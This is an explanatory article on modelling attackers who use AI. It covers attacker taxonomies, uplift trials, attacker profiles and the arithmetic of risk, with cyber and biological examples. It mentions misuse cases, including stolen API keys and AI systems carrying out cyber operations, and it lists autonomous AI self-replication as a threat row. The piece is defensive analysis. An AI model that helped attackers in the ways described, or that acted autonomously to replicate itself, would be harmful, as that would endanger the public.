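# Threat modelling for non-expert attackers who use AI

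## What a threat model is and why attacker skill matters in it

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, what they would need, the steps they would take and what would stop them. The practice comes from computer security and national security, and AI companies now use it to anticipate how people might misuse their systems. Threat modellers have mostly assumed that attackers bring their own skill, so they treated a novice, a person without training in the field of the attack, as a minor danger however strong the motive. AI systems that can explain technical work to a novice, or do it for them, put that judgement in doubt.

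A small clinic might keep patient records on its own server. The records are the asset. The attacker could be an extortion gang or a former receptionist who left on bad terms. Either would have to get into the clinic's network, find the records, copy them before anyone notices, and then use the copy for money or revenge without getting caught. These steps, in order, form the attack chain, and the attacker must complete all of them to cause the harm. The harm is that strangers read private diagnoses and the clinic cancels appointments while it recovers. A defence breaks the chain at some point. For example, the manager could close departing employees' accounts on their last day or add a second check at login.

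An attacker's bottleneck is the step that most limits their chance of success, and it differs between attackers. The former receptionist knows the office and its software but cannot do the technical work, while the gang can do that work but has thousands of other targets and no particular interest in this one. Security staff record these differences in an attacker profile, or persona, which describes one type of attacker by motive, skill, resources, access and persistence. Because budgets are small, managers use the profile to decide what to fix first. A manager worried about the gang will pay for software updates first, while one worried about the receptionist will start by closing old accounts.

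The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, also recommends that developers look for bottlenecks. Its technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises them to find the steps that most obstruct an attacker and concentrate on keeping the model from helping with those. The report asks companies to write down which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable an attacker they have in mind.

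### How security practice has described attackers

Two older schemes show how attacker skill came to matter so much. The first is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies. NIST treats risk as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. For deliberate attacks, assessors typically judge likelihood from three characteristics of the adversary: intent (what they are after), capability (what they can do) and targeting (how specifically they have singled out this organisation). Assessors estimate the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that an attack, once begun, does damage, then combine the two.

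Each characteristic has a five-level scale. The capability scale runs from an adversary with "very limited resources, expertise, and opportunities to support a successful attack" to one with very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, who can mount continuous and coordinated attacks. Every level combines expertise, resources and the number of attacks the adversary can sustain, which is convenient as long as the three rise together. An adversary with no expertise who can carry out several successful attacks doesn't fit any level, because the lack of expertise points to the lowest level and the results point to "moderate" or higher. NIST offers the scales as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and tells them to keep watching for changes in what adversaries can do, so a careful assessor could correct the problem. But an assessor who uses the scale as printed would probably rate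 the novice low.

The second scheme comes from the chipmaker Intel, whose risk managers kept losing time arguing about what words like "spy" and "hacker" meant. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes the company's library of standard attacker types. Casey counted 22 types, although the published tables list 21, from the "mobster" to the untrained employee who does damage by mistake. Eight attributes define each type: intent, access, outcome, limits (how far the person will break the law), resources, skill, objective and visibility. One manufacturing group estimated that the library cut risk assessment time by 30 percent, mostly because people stopped renegotiating definitions.

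Intel's library has four levels of attacker skill. Attackers at "none" have no training in the methods of a targeted attack, and those at "minimal" can copy existing techniques. "Operational" attackers can create new attacks within a narrow field, and "adept" attackers are experts. The library also ties skill to how attackers are organised, so each level of resources implies a minimum level of skill.

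| Resource level | Who this describes | Minimum skill |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person acting alone | None |
| Club | Volunteers who trade tips | Minimal |
| Contest | A short-lived, perhaps anonymous group with a single goal | Operational |
| Team | A formal group with a leader | Operational |
| Organisation | Typically a company | Adept |
| Government | A state body | Adept |

Twelve of the 21 listed types are at the "adept" skill level. Only five are at "none" or "minimal", and one of those is the untrained employee, who means no harm.

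STIX 2.0, a standard vocabulary for exchanging information about threats, rates an attacker's skill and resources separately. It takes its resource levels from Intel, as section *6.2 Attack Resource Level* acknowledges, but has its own scale for skill, from "none" to "strategic". Section *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* explains that a brilliant attacker may have very few resources, while a barely skilled one "might have the resources of an organized crime ring". The standard can therefore describe an attacker who lacks skill but has the money to hire skilled people, which was already possible without AI.

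### The assumption that skill is scarce

The NIST and Intel schemes encourage assessors to think that serious harm requires rare skill, although neither organisation states this. An assessor who ranks attackers by capability will focus mostly on states, organised groups and trained professionals. For many years this was a sensible way to limit the work, because it let defenders set aside most of the people who might want to harm their organisation.

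Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. He reasons that a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and "a lot to lose". If that is right, the need for skill keeps the number of capable people small and selects people who are unlikely to want mass murder.

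There is little evidence that people with the skill to do great harm rarely want to. Amodei points out that the known exceptions are unusual: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. These few cases fit the claim but don't show how strong the correlation is. The argument also fits mass killing better than crime for profit. Skilled extortionists make a living from their skill, as do government hackers. The need for skill therefore protected the clinic only because few people could break in and most of those who could had richer targets.

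### Packaged tools before AI

Ready-made tools had begun to increase the number of people who could attack computers long before chatbots. The term "script kiddie", an insult for someone who attacks computers with programs that other people wrote, dates from the late 1980s. In 1994 a seventeen-year-old released AOHell, which bundled several tools for abusing the online service AOL with basic instructions. Later kits came with technical support from the seller.

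Lipson (2002) wrote *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* for the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that organises responses to internet attacks. A chart in the report shows attacks becoming more sophisticated between 1980 and 2000 while the average intruder's technical knowledge fell. Lipson's explanation was that experts routinely built toolkits that a novice could run with a click. The chart's vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" without units, so it is better read as informed opinion than as measurement. The centre's caseload grew from 6 incidents in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the internet also grew enormously over that period, and the total does not separate novices from experts.

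The assumption about skill survived partly because of what Lipson called the vulnerability exploit cycle. A skilled intruder finds a new weakness and breaks into a few systems. Novices then pick up crude tools that exploit it, automated tools spread, and the number of incidents peaks before warnings and software fixes bring it down. Novices enter this cycle late, with methods that defenders can already study, and depend on victims who have not installed the fix. A toolkit also contains only the methods its maker built into it. If the former receptionist runs one against the clinic and it fails, it offers no help in finding out why or choosing another method.

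Defenders could therefore keep filtering attackers by skill, except when a system was badly maintained. That exception covered many systems. Lipson complained that most internet users lacked the expertise to apply fixes promptly, if they applied them at all. A small clinic without technical staff would have been a typical example.

### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Unlike a toolkit, an AI system can adapt its help to the person using it and to what went wrong. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the change in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what the same person can do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers usually mean an increase in ability that may create or amplify a risk, while people who study work performance use the word without reference to danger. The paper also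 objects that "uplift" implies improvement, when access to AI might change nothing or make people worse at a task. It recommends that a study name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. A threat model benefits from the same details, because help that greatly improves a biology student's work may be useless to someone who has never been in a laboratory.

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so trials compare two groups. One group has the AI system, and the other has a baseline, meaning whatever tools the researchers allow it, often the internet without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that this baseline is getting hard to maintain. Search engines now build AI into their results, some of what participants read online is AI output, and people in the comparison group can use a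 commercial chatbot at home after the session. Each of these problems would tend to make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference. If *p₀* is the success rate at baseline and *p₁* the rate with AI, then

relative uplift = *p₁* / *p₀*  and  absolute uplift = *p₁* − *p₀*.

Suppose 1% of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 3% complete it with the internet and an AI system. The relative uplift is threefold, and the absolute uplift is two percentage points. The ratio can obscure how many novices still fail (97 of every 100), and a two-point difference can sound small even though the same number of attempts now yields three times as many successes. Both figures will be too low if a few people in the comparison group secretly used a chatbot. If that raised the group's success rate to 2%, the measured uplift would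 be only 1.5-fold, or one percentage point.

Knowing how many times AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success isn't enough to judge the danger. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed its models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons, but he gives no starting rate. Tripling a one-in-ten chance would be an emergency, while tripling a one-in-a-million chance might not change anyone's priorities, depending on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

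### Advice and delegation

AI can help an attacker through advice, by telling the person what to do, or through delegation, by carrying out the steps itself. Amodei worries about both. He fears that a model could guide an average person through a long and fragile process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. He also describes people who "rent" highly capable AI to perform tasks for them, which is a form of delegation.

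Advice and delegation pose quite different threats to the clinic. A former receptionist who gets advice still has to carry out the attack, understand the answers and notice when something has gone wrong, so lack of skill is still something of a barrier. One who delegates supplies only a motive, some knowledge of the office and the subscription fee. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes AI that significantly helps non-experts from AI that conducts an attack from start to finish. It adds that the second kind is not limited by a human operator's expertise or working hours and could strike many targets at once. Delegation also makes the idea of uplift harder to apply. A trial of advice measures what a person can do with help, but when the AI system does nearly all the work, the result depends mostly on the system, and the person's training may hardly matter.

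The need for physical work limits how much AI can help with some attacks, since someone still has to handle the materials in a laboratory, whereas most of an attack on a computer network takes place on computers. Trials and tests are needed to establish how much skill AI provides in either field. The clinic's manager could once justify putting the former receptionist near the bottom of the list because the receptionist lacked the skill to carry out an attack. If AI can supply that skill, the threat model needs another filter. Motive, access, money and patience are no more evenly spread than before, and any of them might still separate dangerous people from those who are only angry.

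## How to describe an attacker whose skill comes from AI

In the past, an assessor who called an attacker highly skilled usually meant that the person understood the target, could work alone, would notice a mistake and had somewhere to practise. People acquired these things together over years of training or employment, so assessors had little reason to ask about each one separately. Someone who gets technical ability from an AI system may have only one of them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses.

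*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) splits an attacker's capacity into six attributes: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, and a profile assigns a level, or a range of levels, to each. Zhang's two examples are a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory, and a group of five criminals who rent their tools. The researcher knows the subject but has hardly any money, while the criminals have money but know little about their targets, so they would want different things from an AI system. Calling both "moderately capable" would leave out that difference.

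Zhang's attributes cover what attackers can do but not what they want. They also don't include a separate attribute for access to a model, perhaps because Zhang writes mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A profile of an attacker who depends on AI needs to include both the attacker's goals and their access to a model.

### What to record instead of skill

A description of the attacker should start with what the person knows without AI. Zhang defines this prior knowledge as expertise "independent of what AI can provide". An assessor who raises the rating because the person has a chatbot will count the chatbot twice, once as prior knowledge and once as uplift. Prior knowledge also determines how the person uses the model, since an expert can use it as a collaborator while a novice needs it to fill gaps.

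A second entry covers which models the attacker can use and under what safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so an attacker who wants to avoid supervision gives up some capability. Attackers can also steal access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took a company's API key, the credential that lets software use a model at the owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

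The ability to ask good questions and notice wrong answers belongs in a separate entry. In June 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gave four people, three of whom had never written code, hacking puzzles to solve with either ChatGPT or a search engine. According to DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), the participants found ChatGPT fast to use when they knew what to ask for, but got stuck when they could not find the right question. In one puzzle it gave them a 30-character answer with 25 characters correct, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour on a false trail after a wrong answer of this kind, and called the chatbot's approachability "kind of a false comfort".

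Results from four people and a 2023 model are weak evidence about current systems, which make fewer such mistakes and can check code by running it. Physical work is harder to check. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers who had an AI system received wrong details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused them considerably.

An attacker's practice with AI matters as well as their knowledge of the subject. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Few people could learn laboratory biology that quickly, so the entry for AI practice goes out of date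 sooner than the entry for subject knowledge.

Money for computing matters most to attackers who delegate to AI. Zhang reports that in April 2026 consumer subscriptions cost $20 and $100 a month, and one of the processors that developers use to run and train large models cost about $40,000. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers paid for more computation. Almost all attackers could afford the subscriptions. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money.

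An AI system cannot supply some resources, such as materials, equipment and a place to work. Zhang divides resources into those anyone can get, those an institution lends and can take back, and those the attacker owns. The need for access to a computer network is a weaker barrier than the need for access to a laboratory, because an attacker can get a login by deceiving someone, and AI is good at writing persuasive messages.

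The last entry covers motive, persistence and fear of being caught. Zhang measures persistence as time, using a database of American terrorism cases. Of the 272 cases with usable dates, about 5% involved less than a day of planning, and 98% ended within three years. AI can reduce the patience an attack requires by shortening the work, though it doesn't make the attacker more patient. Fear of being caught interacts with the choice of model, since a commercial account leaves records with the developer and a model on the attacker's own computer does not. Amodei's argument that highly trained people have a lot to lose is also weaker for these attackers, because they can get skill from AI without the career that usually comes with it.

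### Irregular's matrix of actors and kinds of help

A profile describes the person, and the modeller must then work out what AI would add. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, combines levels of attacker expertise with three kinds of help from AI. AI can raise an attacker's expertise, increase the scale at which they work, or help third parties build tools that the attacker then uses. The table paraphrases the rows for human attackers in Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024).

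| Attacker | More expertise | More scale | Tools built by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Can do harm if they already have access | Learns that a cyberattack is an option | Can use the best capabilities that exist today |
| Technical non-expert | Can run an attack from start to finish | Learns that a cyberattack is an option | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Can attack well-defended targets | Tailored phishing and other crime in bulk | Automated attack tool |
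| Cybersecurity expert | Can run a long, stealthy campaign | Finds and ranks targets | Automated attack tool |
| Nation state | New kinds of attack | Many more campaigns | Automated attack tool |

Each cell in the original holds only a few words, so applying them takes some interpretation. For the non-technical person, the important condition is existing access. A former receptionist whose login still works is already inside the clinic's network and might need only advice on what to do there. An equally untrained stranger would have to get in first, and Irregular does not expect extra expertise from AI to be enough for that.

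Irregular expects more of the technical non-expert, who might be a programmer or a network technician with no background in attacking systems. With AI, this person can run the whole attack without existing access, so closing old accounts would stop the receptionist but not the programmer. The difference between the two rows seems to come from the programmer's ordinary ability to install software, read an error message and tell whether a command worked.

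In both rows, the entry under scale is an "information hazard", meaning that the person learns about a method they had not considered. This has little to do with scale in the sense of doing more of something. The entry suggests that AI might increase the number of attackers just by making angry or greedy people aware that they could use computers to attack.

Third-party tools may matter most to the non-technical person, who could use them much as earlier novices used the toolkits Lipson described. Irregular's 2024 matrix lists the autonomous AI model as an attacker in a sixth row, where the concerns are self-improvement and self-replication. The matrix has no cell for a person who gives an autonomous model a target and leaves the attack to it. Anthropic reports that AI carried out or coordinated the steps in most of the cyber operations it described in September 2026, and that anyone can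 get free software for building such systems. As these systems improve, a non-technical person who delegates attacks to them will be harder to distinguish from the technical non-expert.

### The rungs AI cannot add

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the comparison of a gate and a ladder in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The comparison also covers biological and nuclear threats. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and the ladder is everything the attacker can use to get there. The gate's height represents difficulty, not the severity of the harm.

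Most attackers already have some of what an attack requires. A state has staff, buildings and legal authority, an expert has knowledge, and a criminal group may have money and contacts. AI adds some of what is missing by supplying information, writing code, making plans or finding out why something failed. The risk depends on what the attacker still lacks after that. A model might explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges, or write propaganda for someone with no audience, and neither person would be much closer to causing harm. The same model could be far more dangerous when used by an organisation that has the centrifuges or the audience.

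Musheno asks evaluators to record the attacker's starting position, the bottleneck that the model weakens and the physical constraints that remain. This is more useful than a test score alone, which describes the model but gives little information about anyone who might use it. The ladder comparison has a weakness, though, because an attacker cannot skip a step in the attack chain the way a climber can step over a missing rung. The number of steps that AI supplies is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Some of those steps may also fail, as the laboratory volunteers found, and a novice is badly placed to know which.

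### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that evaluators should explicitly model different types of attacker and report uplift for each. According to the paper, a lone actor mostly gains information and help with problems, and is still limited by expertise and physical work. A group can do more with the same information because its members can divide the work and share equipment.

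Insiders are a different problem because they already have legitimate access. Chan and her colleagues point out that insiders can get past identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, so safeguards inside the model do less to stop them. A laboratory employee may not need to ask an AI system for anything that looks suspicious.

States gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do so much. But a modest improvement for a state might still matter more than a large one for a lone actor, since the state can combine it with specialists, private data and advanced facilities. Musheno cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists and industry.

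Treating groups of attackers separately also stops opposite effects from cancelling out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI would change the yearly number of attacks in several scenarios. The largest increases are in phishing and data breaches by attackers at the two lowest of five capability levels. For espionage at the highest level, it estimates that current AI would reduce the number of attacks. These modelled estimates may be wrong, but an average across all attackers would have hidden the difference between them.

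DFRLab asks whether AI makes existing skilled attackers better and whether it enables new people to carry out attacks. These possibilities also call for different policy responses, because the first mainly concerns those who guard government secrets, while the second concerns every organisation that has relied on being too unimportant to attack. Most of the remaining evidence on novices relates to the second possibility.

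### Who counts as a novice

Researchers and companies use "novice" for very different people. The word can mean someone with no technical background, who may not know what a server is, or a physics or statistics graduate who reads scientific papers easily but has never touched a cell culture. It can also mean a programmer who is new to security, or a biology student who knows the theory but is new to the laboratory. All four lack training in the field of the attack, but they differ in almost everything that determines whether an AI system's answers would help them.

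The definitions in developers' safety policies, which Zhang compares, vary in the same way. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in a relevant subject, while the Emirati company G42 refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, uses "novice" only for people with a general education and no specific expertise. She calls people with advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical weapons experience "sub-experts". A recent doctoral graduate in biology could therefore be a sub-expert by her definition, even though they could be called a novice weapon-maker in ordinary speech.

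The difference probably affects the size of the uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, uplift might be small for someone who understands nothing, larger for someone who understands a little, and smaller again for an expert.

A result is easy to misread when a study uses one label for people with very different skills. Suppose researchers recruit 50 programmers and 50 people with no technical background, and describe all 100 as novices. AI raises the programmers' success rate from 10% to 40%, and the others' from zero to 2%. The average rises from 5% to 21%, which describes neither group. A reader who applies the 21% to the general public will greatly overestimate the number of capable attackers, and one who applies it to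 programmers will underestimate their success rate by about half.

People can also misread a sound trial. If people who have never used a chatbot gain nothing from one, a developer might conclude that its model is safe around novices, even though the trial included no science graduates who use chatbots every day. If biology students do well, a newspaper might report that AI lets "anyone" do laboratory work. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned of a further gap between trial participants and attackers. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so trials use students and professionals, who have different motives and much less to fear.

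A better description of the participants would prevent some of these errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* already asks researchers to name the population, but a job title or a degree may not be enough. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of data analysis, recruited people by job, then used a survey of their expertise to sort them into experts and novices. The researchers reasoned that a manager might have a background in data science, and that a software engineer might spend most of the day analysing data. Trials of dangerous tasks could use a similar survey, with separate questions about the subject, practical experience and use of AI.

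### Two worked profiles

The first invented attacker is an extortionist who has worked in sales, is in debt and has no connection with the clinic. Several entries are ranges because a modeller would not know the exact values.

| Attribute | Extortionist | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Ordinary office software; no technical training | Replaces some of it through advice, and much more through delegation |
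| Models and safeguards | A consumer subscription, or a tool that someone else has built on an open-weight model | Determines how much help is available |
| Asking and checking | Persuasive with people; poor at judging technical answers | Helps if the system checks its own work; otherwise little |
| Money for computing | $20 to $1,000 | Amount unchanged, but it buys more capable help |
| Materials, equipment and access | A laptop; no login and no contacts at the clinic | Can help the person seek access; cannot grant it |
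| Motive | Money, from any victim who will pay | Unchanged |
| Persistence | Days to a few weeks for each victim | Unchanged, though the work may take less time |
| Fear of being caught | Moderate; avoids anything that requires a real name | Unchanged |

Technical steps may no longer be the main obstacle for an extortionist who uses AI. They still have to convince the victim that the threat is real and collect the money without revealing their identity, so payment becomes a better place to look for a barrier.

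Attackers may also choose different victims. Experts used to pass over small organisations for richer targets, as Irregular's *Offense at Scale* also observes. A novice whose skill comes from AI doesn't have those alternatives and might be satisfied with a small payment from a clinic. The former receptionist would need a different profile, despite being equally untrained.

The second invented attacker works alone, has a degree in a life science and wants to harm many people.

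| Attribute | Lone actor with a science degree | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | University-level theory, some years old; teaching laboratories at most | Fills gaps in theory; does less for practical skill |
| Models and safeguards | Several consumer subscriptions; could probably run an open-weight model | Determines how much help is available |
| Asking and checking | Precise questions; notices errors in theory more readily than errors in practice | Little change |
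| Money for computing | $1,000 to $50,000 in savings | Amount unchanged, but it buys more capable help |
| Materials, equipment and access | No laboratory and no post at an institution | Unchanged |
| Motive | A grievance against society | Unchanged |
| Persistence | Several months to more than a year | Unchanged, though advice might prevent some discouragement |
| Fear of being caught | Afraid of being stopped beforehand; indifferent to punishment | Unchanged |

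Although this person starts with more knowledge than the extortionist, AI would bring them less close to their goal. Their knowledge entry may keep changing. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological software and found that they could take the first steps in using it, which might lower the expertise such tools demand. But software doesn't provide a laboratory or materials, and this profile depends on those entries. If the same person found a job in a university laboratory, the access entry would change immediately and the profile would become an insider's, close to that of Zhang's graduate researcher. A careful modeller would therefore work through both versions before deciding that lack of access is a sufficient barrier.

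### Whether profiles are stereotypes

A critic could object that these two people are caricatures. Someone who pictures a debt-ridden salesman and an embittered graduate may overlook other kinds of attacker, and the people who cause serious harm are often surprising. Few security planners before 2001 would have put an experienced biodefence researcher such as Bruce Ivins at the top of a list of likely anthrax attackers.

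Recent cases support the objection. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, and a lone activist who used stolen API keys to target European political parties. A modeller who thought of students as low-skilled and poor, and of activists as people who deface websites, would probably have missed both. We also can't tell from the word "undergraduate" how much the two students already knew, so even their case is weak evidence about novices.

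The usual reply is that modellers should build a profile from ranges of attributes, without assuming who the attacker is, and revise it when incidents contradict it. Zhang's taxonomy, for example, describes attackers without reference to identity or affiliation and accepts ranges, such as any time horizon up to a month. With this approach, a modeller could have written down the two undergraduates' profile in advance: plenty of skill with AI, little organisation and modest funds.

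The reply is right, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Zhang's levels allow 12,500 combinations, and whoever chooses the few that an organisation will prepare for can still be prejudiced. The levels are also harder to apply than they look. For example, Zhang says the graduate researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest level of AI skill. But Zhang assigns the second level, which is meant for people who run models themselves.

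Checking profiles against incidents has limits. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, and no company can report misuse it failed to detect. Cyberattacks are common enough for modellers to find and correct bad profiles, but mass-casualty biological attacks are so rare that a bad profile could go uncorrected for decades. Modellers should therefore keep the ranges wide in biological profiles and be especially reluctant to dismiss an attacker because one entry looks weak.

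## How attacker profiles enter a risk estimate

To turn attacker profiles into a risk estimate, a modeller also needs to know how many people fit each one, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm a success does. The usual method multiplies these quantities for each group of attackers and adds up the groups:

expected yearly harm = Σ (*N* × *a* × *s* × *h*)

Expected harm per year is Σ(*N* × *a* × *s* × *h*), where Σ means adding the results for all groups. *N* is the number of people in a group, *a* is the chance that a given member attempts an attack in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. Expected harm is a long-run average, so an attack that kills a million people once in a thousand years has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies.

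Most entries in a profile affect one of these terms. What people know without AI defines the group and therefore its size. Motive and fear of being caught mainly affect how many people attempt an attack. Access to models, the ability to check answers, money, equipment and persistence affect whether an attempt succeeds. Harm depends on what the attacker wants and whom they can reach.

AI can raise or lower the last three terms. More people may attempt an attack if AI makes them aware that they could, as Irregular expects, or if it cuts months of work to a weekend. Fewer may try if they know that AI companies keep records of what users ask. Uplift trials measure the success rate, which can fall when a novice believes a wrong answer from the AI. Harm per success could rise if one person can extort money from many clinics at once, or fall if the new attackers choose small victims. The size of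 the group stays the same because the modeller sorted people by what they know without AI.

### Base rates and uplift ratios

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 experts and 1,000,000 novices could attack the same kind of target, and that every successful attack causes the same harm.

| Group | People | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
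| Novices without AI | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Experts with 1.5-fold uplift | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Novices with tenfold uplift | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Novices with tenfold uplift and twice the attempts | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Without AI, novices make about 100 attempts a year and experts make one, yet experts account for 20 times as many successes (0.2 a year, compared with 0.01 for novices). If AI makes each novice attempt ten times as likely to succeed and each expert attempt 1.5 times as likely, the two groups add similar numbers of successes, 0.09 a year for novices and 0.10 for experts. If AI also doubles the number of novices who try, the novices' addition rises to 0.19, almost twice that of the experts.

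Which group matters more therefore depends on the starting rates as well as the uplift ratios, and nobody knows those rates well. If the novices in this example attempted attacks as often as the experts, their tenfold uplift would add 0.9 successes a year instead of 0.09. An uplift trial can't measure how often people would attempt attacks, because researchers ask every participant to try.

Another simplifying assumption is that every successful attack does equal harm. If an expert's success did ten times as much damage as a novice's, the extra 0.19 novice attacks would do only as much harm as 0.019 expert attacks, and experts would account for more of the risk. The result also depends on whose risk the modeller is estimating. Expert criminals may attack large companies every day but never a clinic. The clinic's manager could therefore set the experts' attempt rate near zero and worry mostly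 about novices, while a defence ministry using the same formula would probably worry mostly about experts.

### Chains and their hardest step

The success rate *s* is the chance that an attacker completes every step in an attack chain. If there are five steps and the attacker has a 0.3 chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If AI raises the chance at three of the steps to 0.9, the overall chance becomes 0.9³ × 0.3², or about 0.066. That is a 27-fold rise, because three steps have each become three times as likely to succeed.

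An attacker might instead have a 0.9 chance at each of four steps and a 0.01 chance at the fifth. The overall chance is then only about 0.0066, a tenth of the previous figure. Perfect help with the four easy steps would raise it to no more than 0.01, while doubling the chance at the hard step to 0.02 would raise it to 0.013. An AI company that tested its model only on the easy steps might report near-perfect results and learn almost nothing about the risk. This is why the Frontier Model Forum's advice to look for bottlenecks makes sense.

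Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, so that getting through one makes an attacker no more likely to get through the next. This is doubtful because attackers differ. In a group where a quarter of the people have a 0.9 chance at every step and the rest have a 0.1 chance, the average chance per step is 0.3, as before. But about 59% of the able quarter complete all five steps, which is almost 15% of the whole group and about 60 times the 0.24% that comes from multiplying the averages. A modeller who puts programmers and people with no technical background into one group of "novices" could make this error. AI may also make the steps dependent, because a model that does one computing task well will often do the next one well, and a user who gets past its safeguards once may be able to do so again.

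Attackers can also try more than once. If the attacker in the first example gets three independent tries at each step, the chance of success at each step rises from 0.3 to about 0.66, and the chance of finishing rises from 0.0024 to 0.12. Tests of AI models show a similar effect. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave 50 hacking tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far out of date. Only 16% of the model's 1,270 runs succeeded, but it solved 12 of the tasks (24%) at least once.

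Repeated tries help less when a person keeps making the same mistake, and AI could help a great deal by explaining what went wrong. Trying again takes much less time and material on a computer than in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks. In both settings a failed attempt may alert somebody, so the tenth try can be riskier for the attacker than the first.

### Models of biological risk

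Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a risk chain to ask whether a biological release would more likely come from weak actors or powerful ones. In their model, an actor's chance of completing each independent step follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. They found that a release would probably still come from a powerful actor, but that weaker actors could quickly become the more likely source if the chain had fewer steps.

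Suppose, for illustration, that a weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step of an attack, a powerful actor has a 90% chance, and there are 10,000 weak actors for every powerful one. If everyone tries a five-step attack once, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the 10,000 weak actors combined and 0.59 for the powerful one. With four steps, the figures are 1 and 0.66. An AI system that did one entire step for anyone who asked would therefore multiply the weak actors' expected successes by ten but increase the powerful actor's by only about 11%.

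Sandberg and Nelson's result depends on the shapes of the two curves, for which there is little data, and on the steps being independent. They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in creating a new biological agent of the most serious kind is vastly harder than the others, and that AI would not make it much easier. If so, only well-resourced actors could create such an agent, and evidence that novices had improved at the earlier steps would make little difference to that risk. Montague's argument is theoretical, though, and because it concerns new agents, it does much less to rule out attacks with known ones.

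*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts numbers into a version of the formula for one scenario, in which a person acting alone or a group of up to five causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, divides the world's potential attackers by education and counts only those who could afford the equipment. The figures with AI assume a hypothetical future system that enables a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps people plan an attack.

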